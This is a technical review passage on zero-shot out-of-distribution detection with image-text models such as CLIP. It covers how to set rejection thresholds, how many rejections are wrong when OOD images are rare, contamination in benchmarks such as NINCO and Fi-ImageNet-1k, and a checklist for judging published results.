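Papers on zero-shot detection usually take the threshold as given. *CLIPScope* (2024) assumes no known-class images and no knowledge of how known-class or unseen-class images are distributed, yet its problem statement begins "Given a threshold". Ansari and colleagues also take the threshold as given. Accuracy can evaluate a detector once its threshold is set, but according to *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), researchers typically choose that threshold with a validation set, which a zero-shot user lacks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, points out that a deployed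 detector works at a single threshold and is penalized for false alarms.

### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest option is to choose one number in advance and use it for every list. This fails badly with MCM at its usual temperature of 1, because the scores shrink as the list grows. The threshold that Ming and colleagues estimated for 100 names was about 0.011. With 10 names, every score is at least 0.1, so the same threshold would accept every image. With 1,000 names, even an impossibly good match, with a cosine of 1 for one name and −1 for all the others, scores only

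e / (e + 999 · e⁻¹) ≈ 0.0073

so the threshold would reject every image.

Multiplying the score by the number of names mostly corrects for the length of the list. By the earlier approximation, a score of 0.011 with 100 names means the best match is about 0.10 above the average match, and a user could use that gap as the threshold for a list of any length. But the typical gap also depends on how similar the names are. If all the names are dog breeds, gaps are small, and a picture of a listed breed might have a gap of only 0.04 and be rejected.

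Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024), in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, tested a fixed cut-off on a simpler task, in which the user names only one class. Their detector accepts an image if its cosine similarity to that name exceeds the cut-off. They chose the cut-off that worked best over 1,000 such tasks made from labelled ImageNet images, then used it on six other datasets. The developer needs labelled images to choose the cut-off, but can collect them once, before any user names a class.

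The best cut-off varied from task to task. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, images matched broad names such as "Plants" less closely than narrow ones, so a cut-off suited to narrow names would reject many plants. The ImageNet cut-off worked well for food, textures and some middle levels of the iNaturalist hierarchy, but was far from the best elsewhere.

### Rejecting when a negative label matches best

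Negative labels provide a cut-off that changes with each image. The detector rejects an image if a negative label matches it better than any known class name does, so the user doesn't have to choose a threshold.

This rule works poorly for images that resemble nothing on either list. Suppose the only known name is "dog" and the negative labels are "wolf", "fox" and "coyote". A photograph of woven cloth might have a similarity of 0.16 with "dog" and 0.14 with each of the others. The detector would accept it as a dog, although all four matches are very weak.

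Bendou and colleagues combine this comparison with their fixed cut-off. They ask a language model for ten things that look like the known class, average the text vectors of those names, and measure the image's similarity to the average. The new cut-off is halfway between that similarity and the ImageNet value. If the ImageNet value is 0.26, the cut-off for the cloth is (0.14 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.20, and the detector rejects the cloth. A dark photograph of a dog, with similarities of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.20 to the average, gets a cut-off of 0.23 and passes, though the fixed cut-off alone would have rejected it.

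The results are macro F1 scores, which average one score for acceptances and one for rejections, each combining precision and recall. Half of the test images belonged to the named class, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Rule | Uses the ImageNet cut-off | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off alone | Yes | 78.8% |
| Reject if any negative label matches better | No | 65.6% |
| Reject if the average negative label matches better | No | 66.2% |
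| Halfway between the fixed cut-off and the average negative label | Yes | 79.6% |
| ZOC, with words from a caption of the image | No | 78.2% |
| CLIPN, with a negated prompt | No | 62.7% |
| CLIPN combined with the fixed cut-off | Yes | 76.7% |

The fixed cut-off accounts for nearly all of the combined rule's performance, since adding the negative labels raised macro F1 by only 0.8 points. ZOC does almost as well without a cut-off from labelled images. Its negative labels come from the test image, so a picture of cloth is likely to produce words that match cloth. These averages also combine very different results across subjects. The combined rule scored 94% on food but only 60% on iNaturalist, where the other images showed close relatives of the named group.

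### CLIPN's two decision rules

Wang and colleagues proposed two rules for CLIPN that they call threshold-free. Let pⱼ be the ordinary softmax probability of known name j, and qⱼ be the probability that the negated version of that name matches the image better than the ordinary version does.

The competing-to-win rule looks only at the name with the highest pⱼ, here called name b. It accepts the image if

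1 − q_b ≥ q_b

which means that q_b is at most 0.5.

The agreeing-to-differ rule uses all K names. It creates an extra "unknown" class with the probability

p_unknown = 1 − Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ) pⱼ

and accepts the image if p_unknown ≤ maxⱼ pⱼ. Because the pⱼ add up to 1, p_unknown equals Σⱼ qⱼ pⱼ, the average of the negation probabilities weighted by how well each name matches.

The two rules can give opposite answers, as these made-up values show:

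| Photograph | p for dog, cat, horse | q for dog, cat, horse | p_unknown | Competing-to-win | Agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear match | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.63 | Reject | Accept |
| Several similar matches | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.54 | Accept | Reject |

Wang and colleagues introduced agreeing-to-differ because they considered competing-to-win too aggressive when no name clearly stands out.

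Both rules contain a threshold, although the user doesn't set it. In agreeing-to-differ, the threshold depends on the list of known classes. If ten similar breeds match an image equally well, the highest pⱼ is 0.1, and the detector accepts the image only if p_unknown is 0.1 or less. If the list has only one name, its probability is always 1 and the detector never rejects an image.

Competing-to-win uses a threshold of 0.5 whatever classes are listed, but this may not suit unseen classes that look like listed ones. CLIPN's training gives an image's own caption the same total weight as all the other captions in the batch, and most of those probably describe something very different. The threshold may therefore separate dogs from buses but not a listed moth from an unlisted one.

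Wang and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95, which evaluate the scores behind these rules rather than the decisions. They also report one count of decisions, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as OOD. Ordinary MSP wrongly accepted 666, 410 and 171 OOD images at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while agreeing-to-differ wrongly accepted 45. The count doesn't show that agreeing-to-differ makes better decisions, because a stricter cut-off also reduces wrong acceptances and they don't say how many known-class images each rule rejected.

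Bendou and colleagues report less favourable results. Their version of CLIPN compares the ordinary prompt with the negated one, which for a single class amounts to competing-to-win. It scored 42.5% on iNaturalist, worse than random guessing. It also failed when images of the named class were rare. They attribute this to its tendency to accept too many images of other classes.

### Fitting the cut-off to unlabelled test images

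A detector can also set its threshold from the scores of recent test images, without knowing which are OOD. In *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate the resulting decisions were.

Their baseline uses MCM with a temperature of 0.01 and keeps a queue of 512 scores. It divides the scores into a high group and a low group at the cut-off λ that makes each group as compact as possible:

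λ = the value that minimises Var(scores above λ) + Var(scores at or below λ)

For scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the best cut-off lies between 0.3 and 0.8. This method gave better results than any fixed cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, on average over six lists of known classes.

The method assumes that the scores form two groups, one for images of known classes and one for images of unseen classes. For example, if four images are all of known classes and have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the method still splits them in the middle and rejects two of them.

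Cao and colleagues developed AdaND to improve on this baseline. It trains a small detector on CLIP's image vectors, using the baseline's decisions as training labels and leaving CLIP unchanged. AdaND also inserts an image of random noise after every eight test images, so there is always something to reject. It fits its cut-off to the new detector's scores in the same way as the baseline.

The known classes in the table are the ImageNet classes. The mixed streams contain equal numbers of known-class and OOD images, and their figures are averages over the four usual OOD datasets (one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures).

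| Test images | Detector | Known-class images accepted and named correctly | OOD images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | MCM with fitted cut-off | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Mixed | AdaND without added noise | 60.6% | 91.7% |
| Mixed | AdaND | 62.2% | 88.7% |
| Known classes only | MCM with fitted cut-off | 47.7% | – |
| Known classes only | AdaND without added noise | 37.5% | – |
| Known classes only | AdaND | 64.0% | – |

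The fitted cut-off probably rejected more known-class images than the 5% that the FPR95 threshold would have rejected. Ming and colleagues' figures imply that the same size of CLIP classifies about 67% of ImageNet images correctly when it rejects none. If that also holds here, the fitted cut-off rejected at least 14% of known-class images in the mixed streams and 19% when there were no OOD images. But it also rejected more OOD images, 82% compared with 57% for MCM at the FPR95 threshold, although the two tests used different temperatures.

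The added noise makes AdaND much better when every image is of a known class, but it can hurt near-OOD detection. On the near-OOD collection NINCO, AdaND rejected 56% of OOD images with the noise and 78% without it, while MCM with the fitted cut-off rejected 72%. Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the cut-off may separate noise from photographs instead of known classes from unseen ones.

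Cao and colleagues also tested OOD shares of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. A moth camera on which 1% of pictures show unlisted species falls between 0% and 25%. A queue of 512 of its images would contain about five OOD images, probably too few to form a separate group. The fitted cut-off also makes each decision depend on earlier images, as AdaNeg's memory does.

### Generated images and calibration sets

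A user could use an image generator to make pictures of each known class, score them, and choose the threshold that 95% of them pass. This assumes that generated pictures score about the same as the user's own photographs. A generated moth is likely to be sharp and centred, while many moths in camera-trap photographs are blurred or partly hidden. If the generated pictures score higher, the threshold will be too strict and the detector will reject more than 5% of the real known-class images.

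Using real photographs of known classes avoids this problem but is no longer zero-shot, even by Miyai and colleagues' definition. The departure is small, because CLIP needs no further training and someone only has to confirm that each photograph shows a known class, without labelling which one.

Nineteen such pictures are enough to set a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images on average. The user sets the threshold at the lowest of the nineteen scores. A new known-class image from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all the others and being rejected. A threshold based on so few pictures is unreliable, with about a 14% chance of accepting fewer than 90% of known-class images. With 199 pictures and a threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the average is still 95%, but the true acceptance rate will usually be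 between 92% and 98%.

A calibration set of known-class images doesn't show how many OOD images the detector will accept. It also becomes outdated if the camera, the season or the class list changes.

### How many rejections are wrong

Even with the right threshold, the rejected images may be mostly of known classes. MCM's average FPR95 of 42.74% on ImageNet means that it rejects about 57% of OOD images at a threshold that also rejects 5% of known-class images. Here is what happens with 1,000 images:

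| OOD images among the 1,000 | OOD images rejected | Known-class images rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 286 | 25 | 8% | 214 |
| 100 | 57 | 45 | 44% | 43 |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 90% | 4 |

The detector has the same FPR95 in every row. Only the share of OOD images changes, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on that share. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports average precision, which is based on how many flagged items are truly OOD, separately for each proportion of OOD observations.

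An ecologist with 10 unlisted moths among 1,000 pictures would review about 55 rejections to find 6 of them. The other 4 would be among the 945 accepted pictures. This is much better than checking 55 pictures at random, which would find one unlisted moth about half the time. But if the program deleted its rejections automatically, it would discard about 50 pictures of listed moths to remove 6 of unlisted ones.

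A better detector wouldn't solve this problem at the same threshold. A detector with an FPR95 of zero would reject all 10 unlisted moths, but it would also reject about 50 listed ones, so 83% of its rejections would be wrong. To reduce the wrong rejections to about 5, the threshold would have to accept 99.5% of known-class images. Setting it by the method above would require at least 199 calibration images, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector would accept at that threshold.

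If someone is going to review the pictures anyway, the detector can sort them by score so the reviewer can start with the lowest. An ecologist with time for 50 pictures a night can check the 50 lowest-scoring ones without setting a threshold. This uses only the ranking, which zero-shot papers measure, but the ecologist won't know whether any unlisted moths remain among the other pictures.

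## Testing a detector and reading its results

An ecologist who checks only the 50 lowest-scoring pictures each night relies on the detector's ranking. Detectors are usually tested on other people's images, and some of those tests are flawed. In several popular OOD datasets, more than half of the images show a known class, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse FPR95.

### How to build a fair test

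Each choice in a test should come before anyone sees results that could influence it:

1. Choose the known classes. The list should resemble a real user's list in length and subject, since the best score for one list can be a poor score for another.
2. Choose the unseen classes without looking at any detector's scores.
3. Look at every OOD image and remove it if it shows a known class, even in the background.
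4. Fix the model, the prompts, the word lists and all numerical settings.
5. Run the detector, and report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

The ImageNet-O dataset breaks the second rule. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) explain in *In or Out?* that its builders chose images that a ResNet-50 classifier labelled with high confidence. This makes the test especially hard for ResNet-50 and similar networks, and probably easier for a model that makes different mistakes, so it is a poor way to compare them.

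The third rule avoids disputes like the earlier one over a picture of a bee on a flower, because an image with no object from the known classes is OOD for every user.

For the fourth rule, *OpenOOD v1.5* supplies separate images for tuning. For ImageNet-1k, it sets aside 5,000 known-class images and 1,763 OOD images from classes that are not among the test's OOD classes. A zero-shot developer could tune on the OOD images without learning which unseen classes the test contains, but tuning on the known-class images would break the zero-shot condition.

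### The usual ImageNet-1k tests

Most of the results in earlier sections come from four OOD datasets that *MOS* (2021) assembled for ImageNet-1k. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 images of 110 plant species, chosen by hand because ImageNet has no class for them. Textures has 5,640 images of surface patterns. SUN and Places each have about 10,000 images from 50 selected scene types. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that another group used Places without this selection, so two published figures for "Places" may refer to different images.

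All four are mostly far-OOD. *OpenOOD* originally defined a near-OOD dataset as one whose images differ from the known images only in what they show, and a far-OOD dataset as one whose images also have an obviously different style. This definition is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes cover so many subjects. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore sorts the ImageNet datasets by how well existing detectors do on them, which makes near-OOD images harder than far-OOD images by construction, whatever they look like. The near-OOD group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images of 980 classes. The far-OOD group contains the plants, Textures and OpenImage-O.

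Testers can also split ImageNet itself, using some of its classes as known and others as unseen. The lookalike lists ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are an example. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ImageNet-10 copies the mix of classes in CIFAR-10 but uses high-resolution pictures. Both parts of such a split come from the same source, so differences in photographic style give a detector little help. However, the split inherits ImageNet's labelling errors.

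### Known objects in OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD datasets and counted those that showed an ImageNet class. They found two kinds of contamination. Sometimes a class in the OOD dataset overlaps with a known class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the classes are different, but the picture happens to contain a known object. For example, a table knife may lie beside a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras.

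Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much this contamination matters for EVA02-L, a strong supervised classifier. They compared its FPR95 on each full dataset with its FPR95 on the inspected images that remained after cleaning. The contamination figures in the table come from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
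|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

The exact values are uncertain because each figure is the best of 21 scores, chosen separately for each dataset, and some cleaned samples have only about 150 images. The overall effect is still large, with well over half of the apparent errors disappearing on Places and Species.

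Contamination can also reverse a ranking. If a share c of the "OOD" images show a known class, and the detector accepts a share a of those and a share f of the true OOD images, then

measured FPR95 = c · a + (1 − c) · f

Suppose c, the share of OOD test images that contain known objects, is 40%. A good detector accepts 95% of the images with known objects and 10% of the true OOD images, so its measured FPR95 is 44%. A worse detector misses half of the known objects and accepts 25% of the true OOD images, but it gets a better measured FPR95 of 35%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct.

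The formula implies that a lower FPR95 on Places is not clear evidence of a better zero-shot detector. A detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects and rejected every true OOD image would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. NegLabel's published figure is lower, at 35.6%. If the inspected images are typical, NegLabel must have rejected at least 40% of the images that contain known objects to reach that figure. Many of those objects may be small or in the background, though, and some users would be happy to reject such images.

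SSB-hard causes a similar problem for near-OOD results. The near-OOD figures given earlier for ANTS and CoEvo are averages over NINCO and SSB-hard, so contamination probably accounts for part of both figures.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid these errors. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, most of them animals, plants and other organisms from the Species dataset. The team researched each class, inspected every image, and removed any that contained an object from a known class or an ambiguous object. They displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 known classes.

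They interpreted the known classes broadly. The ImageNet class "orangutan" also carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, so one could argue that a Sumatran orangutan is OOD. They still left Sumatran orangutans out of the OOD test images, because it is reasonable for a detector to accept them.

NINCO has about 90 images per class, enough to show which unseen classes a detector wrongly accepts. The best combination tested in the NINCO paper, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal images and 84% of doughnut images, often mistaking the seals for sea lions and the doughnuts for bagels. It made few errors on other classes. An average over all 64 classes would hide these differences, so the paper recommends publishing the result for each class.

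The NINCO paper also tests detectors on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as all-black and all-white pictures, similar to what a blocked lens or broken camera could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the set. Methods that did well on photographs often failed these tests. The Mahalanobis score failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models, while an adaptation of MCM to ordinary classifiers failed more than one on only seven. Zero-shot CLIP passed most of the tests, but it was clearly worse on NINCO's photographs than classifiers trained on ImageNet.

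### OOD images inside ImageNet

The datasets described so far all take their OOD images from outside ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers normally use as known-class test images. Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images within that set. They started with ReImageNet, a project that re-labelled all 50,000 images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. The annotators marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain".

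For each of the 2,597 images, new annotators received five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, which could choose an ImageNet class or propose another name
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label

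Two annotators then independently judged each image as OOD, known, or ambiguous, proposing a name if they chose OOD. They could choose OOD only if no known object was visible anywhere in the image. Their verdict was final if they agreed; otherwise a third annotator joined them, and the image became ambiguous unless all three reached the same verdict.

They classified 655 images as OOD, 962 as known and 980 as ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained a known class. Deciding whether a picture belongs to any of 1,000 classes is difficult for trained people too.

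The 655 OOD images became the Fi-ImageNet-1k dataset. They show 522 things that ImageNet has no class for, and 58% of the images are of animals. The annotators marked 358 images as close relatives of the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others are further from their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but they also affect the usual tests, which treat them as known. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where a detector rejects 5% of the known-class images, or 2,500 of the 50,000. A perfect detector would correctly reject all 655, which would make up about a quarter of those 2,500. Existing detectors accept most of the 655, so the effect is small for now.

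### Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues first tested supervised models, each with 21 different scores. The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, came from using a variant of the Mahalanobis score with DINOv3-7B, a large image model trained without labels, to which they added a linear layer trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 did worst of the eight main models. Even with its best score, its FPR95 was 80.2%. They then tried 22 more classifiers, and none beat 64.4%. EVA02-L reached 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO.

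They also tested eight image-text models that had no ImageNet training. Using only the names of the known classes, the models had FPR95 values from 71.8% to 87.0%, taking the best of seven scores for each. The older CLIP-B/16, which most zero-shot papers use, had the worst result.

Then they added negative labels from four sources. The first was WordNet, with labels chosen by NegLabel's selection rule. For the second, they used EOE, which prompts a language model for 500 outlier categories. For the third, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 "siblings" of each known class, meaning things a person could easily mistake for it in a photograph, and got about 19,600 labels. The fourth was an oracle vocabulary of the 522 true names. The table gives FPR95 for four of the eight models and the mean for all eight.

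| Model | Known names only | WordNet | EOE | Siblings | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean of eight models | 77.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

The siblings helped every model much more than WordNet did. This fits the earlier argument that NegLabel's rule tends to leave out names close to the known ones, such as "tayra", which is probably close to "weasel".

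Siblings are a bad choice when the unseen classes are unlike the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same vocabularies on other datasets, again averaging FPR95 over eight models:

| OOD images | WordNet | Siblings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
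| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Mean of the 13 other datasets | 47.2% | 58.3% | 46.8% |

ImageNet-OOD is another hand-checked dataset, with about 31,800 images. A user who can't predict the unseen classes would do best to use both vocabularies together. This combination lost almost no performance on Fi-ImageNet-1k and had the lowest average elsewhere.

Some of these figures depend on choices made with the test images. Rozumnyi and colleagues used EOE's fine-grained prompt because it worked best on Fi-ImageNet-1k. EOE's other two prompts gave 78.4%, about the same as MCM's 79.7%, and 83.4%, which is worse. They also chose the size of the WordNet list using this dataset. But they encoded the labels with ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a …" instead of NegLabel's "The nice …", which may have made the WordNet result worse than the published detector would achieve.

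### What the oracle vocabulary shows

Mean FPR95 is 45 points lower with the true names than with the siblings. The images, models and formula are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the labels. For the larger models, the image and text vectors therefore contain enough information to reject nearly all of these images when the right names are available. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary is the limiting factor.

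That conclusion is weaker for CLIP-B/16, which still accepted a third of the OOD images when it was given the true names of their classes, so a better vocabulary alone would not make it reliable on this test.

The oracle also has the advantage of containing only the right names. A real vocabulary that included all 522 names would also have thousands of others, and some would match pictures of known classes and push the threshold down. There is some sign of this effect in the sibling experiments. When Rozumnyi and colleagues increased the number of siblings from 20 per class to all those GPT-5.4 had produced in ten attempts, about 74 per class, FPR95 rose from about 59% to 61%. So part of the 45-point gap may remain even with perfect coverage.

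The annotators' method favours the oracle too, because they kept an image only if they could give it a specific name and discarded 980 that they could not resolve. A camera in the field will also photograph blurred, half-hidden or undescribed animals, for which there may be no correct name to add.

In the study, GPT-5.4 wrote the siblings from class names alone, but it also described the images for the annotators. If the annotators tended to adopt its wording, its siblings would match the true names more often than another model's would. Testing siblings from a different language model would be a useful check.

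### How far to trust Fi-ImageNet-1k

With 655 images, chance has a noticeable effect. For a true FPR95 of p and n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 65% and n = 655, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±3.7 points. The 16-point difference between WordNet and siblings is far too large to be chance. The 0.6-point difference between DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L is too small to be meaningful, and the ranking of the best few scores for any one model is also unreliable. The dataset has little more than one image per unseen class, so it can't provide class-by-class results like NINCO's.

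All 655 images had also passed as a known class when people verified the labels during ImageNet's construction. This makes the dataset a good test of the hardest cases, but it doesn't measure how many OOD images a user's detector would accept. An ecologist whose unexpected pictures are mostly leaves and raindrops should expect much better results.

Mislabelled training images are another concern, but only for the supervised models. ImageNet's training images were collected in the same way as its validation images, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If the training set has tayras labelled "weasel", a classifier trained on it learns to call tayras weasels, and so it accepts the tayras in the test.

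Wrong training labels can harm OOD detection. *COOkeD* includes a test on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the training labels are wrong. A ResNet-18 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-10 images fell from 83.2% with the correct labels to 71.6% with the wrong ones. Zero-shot CLIP stayed at 74.0% because it never used the labels. ImageNet has far fewer errors (Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6% for the validation set), so the effect there should be smaller.

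Errors learned from mislabelled images can't explain all of the difficulty, since image-text models did no better with the known names alone. But the captions those models trained on might contain the same mistakes. ImageNet's builders found its pictures by searching the web for class names, so a tayra that came up for "weasel" may have had that word in its caption. Removing the mislabelled images from the training set and training again would show how much the errors matter for supervised models. Seven of the eight image-text models beat the best supervised result when they were also given the names of sibling classes, but until that test is done, this is weak evidence that zero-shot detection is better in general.

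The dataset was also not yet public when the paper appeared, so other researchers could not check the 655 labels.

### Images in a different style

Full-spectrum tests include known classes in unfamiliar forms. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the three sets of known-class images that these tests add for ImageNet: corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C), pictures in other styles such as paintings (ImageNet-R), and a newly collected set of photographs (ImageNetV2).

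Both zero-shot and supervised detectors got worse in the full-spectrum test in *COOkeD*. With the plant photographs as OOD images, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 81.9% for zero-shot CLIP and from 87.1% to 76.3% for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. On NINCO, it fell from 75.1% to 66.2% for CLIP and from 77.7% to 63.9% for the ResNet-18, which put the ResNet-18 below CLIP.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, tested a new version of NegLabel on changed images. Instead of trying to remove dictionary words that describe known classes, such as "puppy", their method subtracts the estimated effect of these words. If a share t of the words describe known classes, then

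average match with true negative labels = (average match with all words − t · average match with known-class words) / (1 − t)

For example, if the two averages on the right are 10 and 12 and t is 0.5, the corrected average is (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8. The method cannot identify which words describe known classes, so it estimates the average for those words from slightly altered copies of the known names' vectors. It also cannot measure t, which Peng and colleagues set to 0.5.

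The table gives average FPR95 over the four usual OOD datasets with CLIP-B/16. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Known-class images | MCM | NegLabel | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 43.9% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Sketches | 70.1% | 27.4% | 26.1% |
| Paintings and other styles (ImageNet-R) | 76.7% | 20.6% | 18.4% |
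| ImageNet-A | 80.9% | 43.2% | 38.7% |

The debiased version improves on NegLabel by 1 to 5 points in every row, much less than NegLabel improves on MCM. The 68.46% for Places in the sketch result appears to be a misprint, since the published average implies 38.46%. The rows are better for comparing methods than styles, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

FPR95 uses a different threshold for each row, one that accepts 95% of the sketches in the sketch test and 95% of the paintings in the painting test. In practice, a user normally has one threshold for all images. If that threshold accepts 95% of ordinary photographs and sketches score lower, the detector will reject more than 5% of the sketches, but the table doesn't show how many more.

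### Unfamiliar subjects, and adding labelled images

CLIP's training data contains far more captioned photographs of everyday objects than of specialist subjects. *COOkeD* tests specialist subjects with satellite pictures of land types and close-ups of textures, treating some classes in each dataset as known and others as near-OOD. Using the class names, CLIP-B/16 correctly classified only 70% of the satellite pictures from known classes, while a ResNet-18 trained on labelled examples correctly classified 99.8%.

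COOkeD itself is a detector that combines zero-shot CLIP with two classifiers trained on labelled images. One is an ordinary network and the other is a linear layer on CLIP's image vectors. For each image, COOkeD averages the probabilities that the three classifiers give to each known class. Its score is

S(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x)

where pₖ is the averaged probability of class k. The score is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and more negative when the probability is spread out. Averaging before scoring makes use of disagreement. If three classifiers are each 90% sure of a different name, the average gives each name only about a third, and the image gets a low score. Averaging their separate confidences would give 90% and hide the disagreement.

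The table gives AUROC with CLIP-B/16. COOkeD also uses a ResNet-50.

| Known classes | MCM, near-OOD | NegLabel, near-OOD | COOkeD, near-OOD | MCM, far-OOD | NegLabel, far-OOD | COOkeD, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68.9% | 73.2% | 76.3% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 86.9% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 90.6% |
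| Satellite pictures | 71.9% | 65.9% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Textures | 61.8% | 55.0% | 79.4% | 86.9% | 90.7% | 97.9% |

Whether NegLabel outperforms MCM depends on the kind of images. On both ImageNet lists, NegLabel is better throughout. On satellite pictures and textures, it is better at far-OOD detection but worse at near-OOD detection, where its result on textures is close to chance. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss this weakness in near-OOD detection.

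COOkeD improves near-OOD detection most on subjects where CLIP is weakest, with a gain of more than 20 points on satellite images. On ImageNet-1k, it gains only 3 points over NegLabel, and some purely supervised methods outperform it. SCALE, for example, averages 88.9% over near-OOD and far-OOD images, compared with 84.9% for COOkeD with CLIP-B/16.

Test results on satellite pictures and textures are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on other specialist images. Chest X-rays, for instance, look much alike to an untrained eye, and the signs that separate one disease from another can be small. A hospital would need results on its own kind of image, with diseases left off the list of known classes serving as the unseen classes.

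### A checklist for published claims

1. What does the detector use besides the known names? Labelled images, extra training, a language model and earlier test images all change what the result means.
2. Could the developers have fixed every prompt, word list and setting before they knew which OOD images the test would use?
3. Did anyone check the OOD images for known objects? Treat results on Places, Species and SSB with caution unless the researchers cleaned them.
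4. Are near-OOD and far-OOD results separate, and are there results for individual unseen classes?
5. Do the known classes resemble yours in number, similarity and subject?
6. Do the methods in the comparison use the same model, weights and prompts, and did the researchers run the baselines themselves?
7. Is the improvement larger than the sampling error and the gain that tuning alone could produce?
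8. Which known-class images set the threshold, and how many of the rejections would be wrong if OOD images were as rare as you expect?
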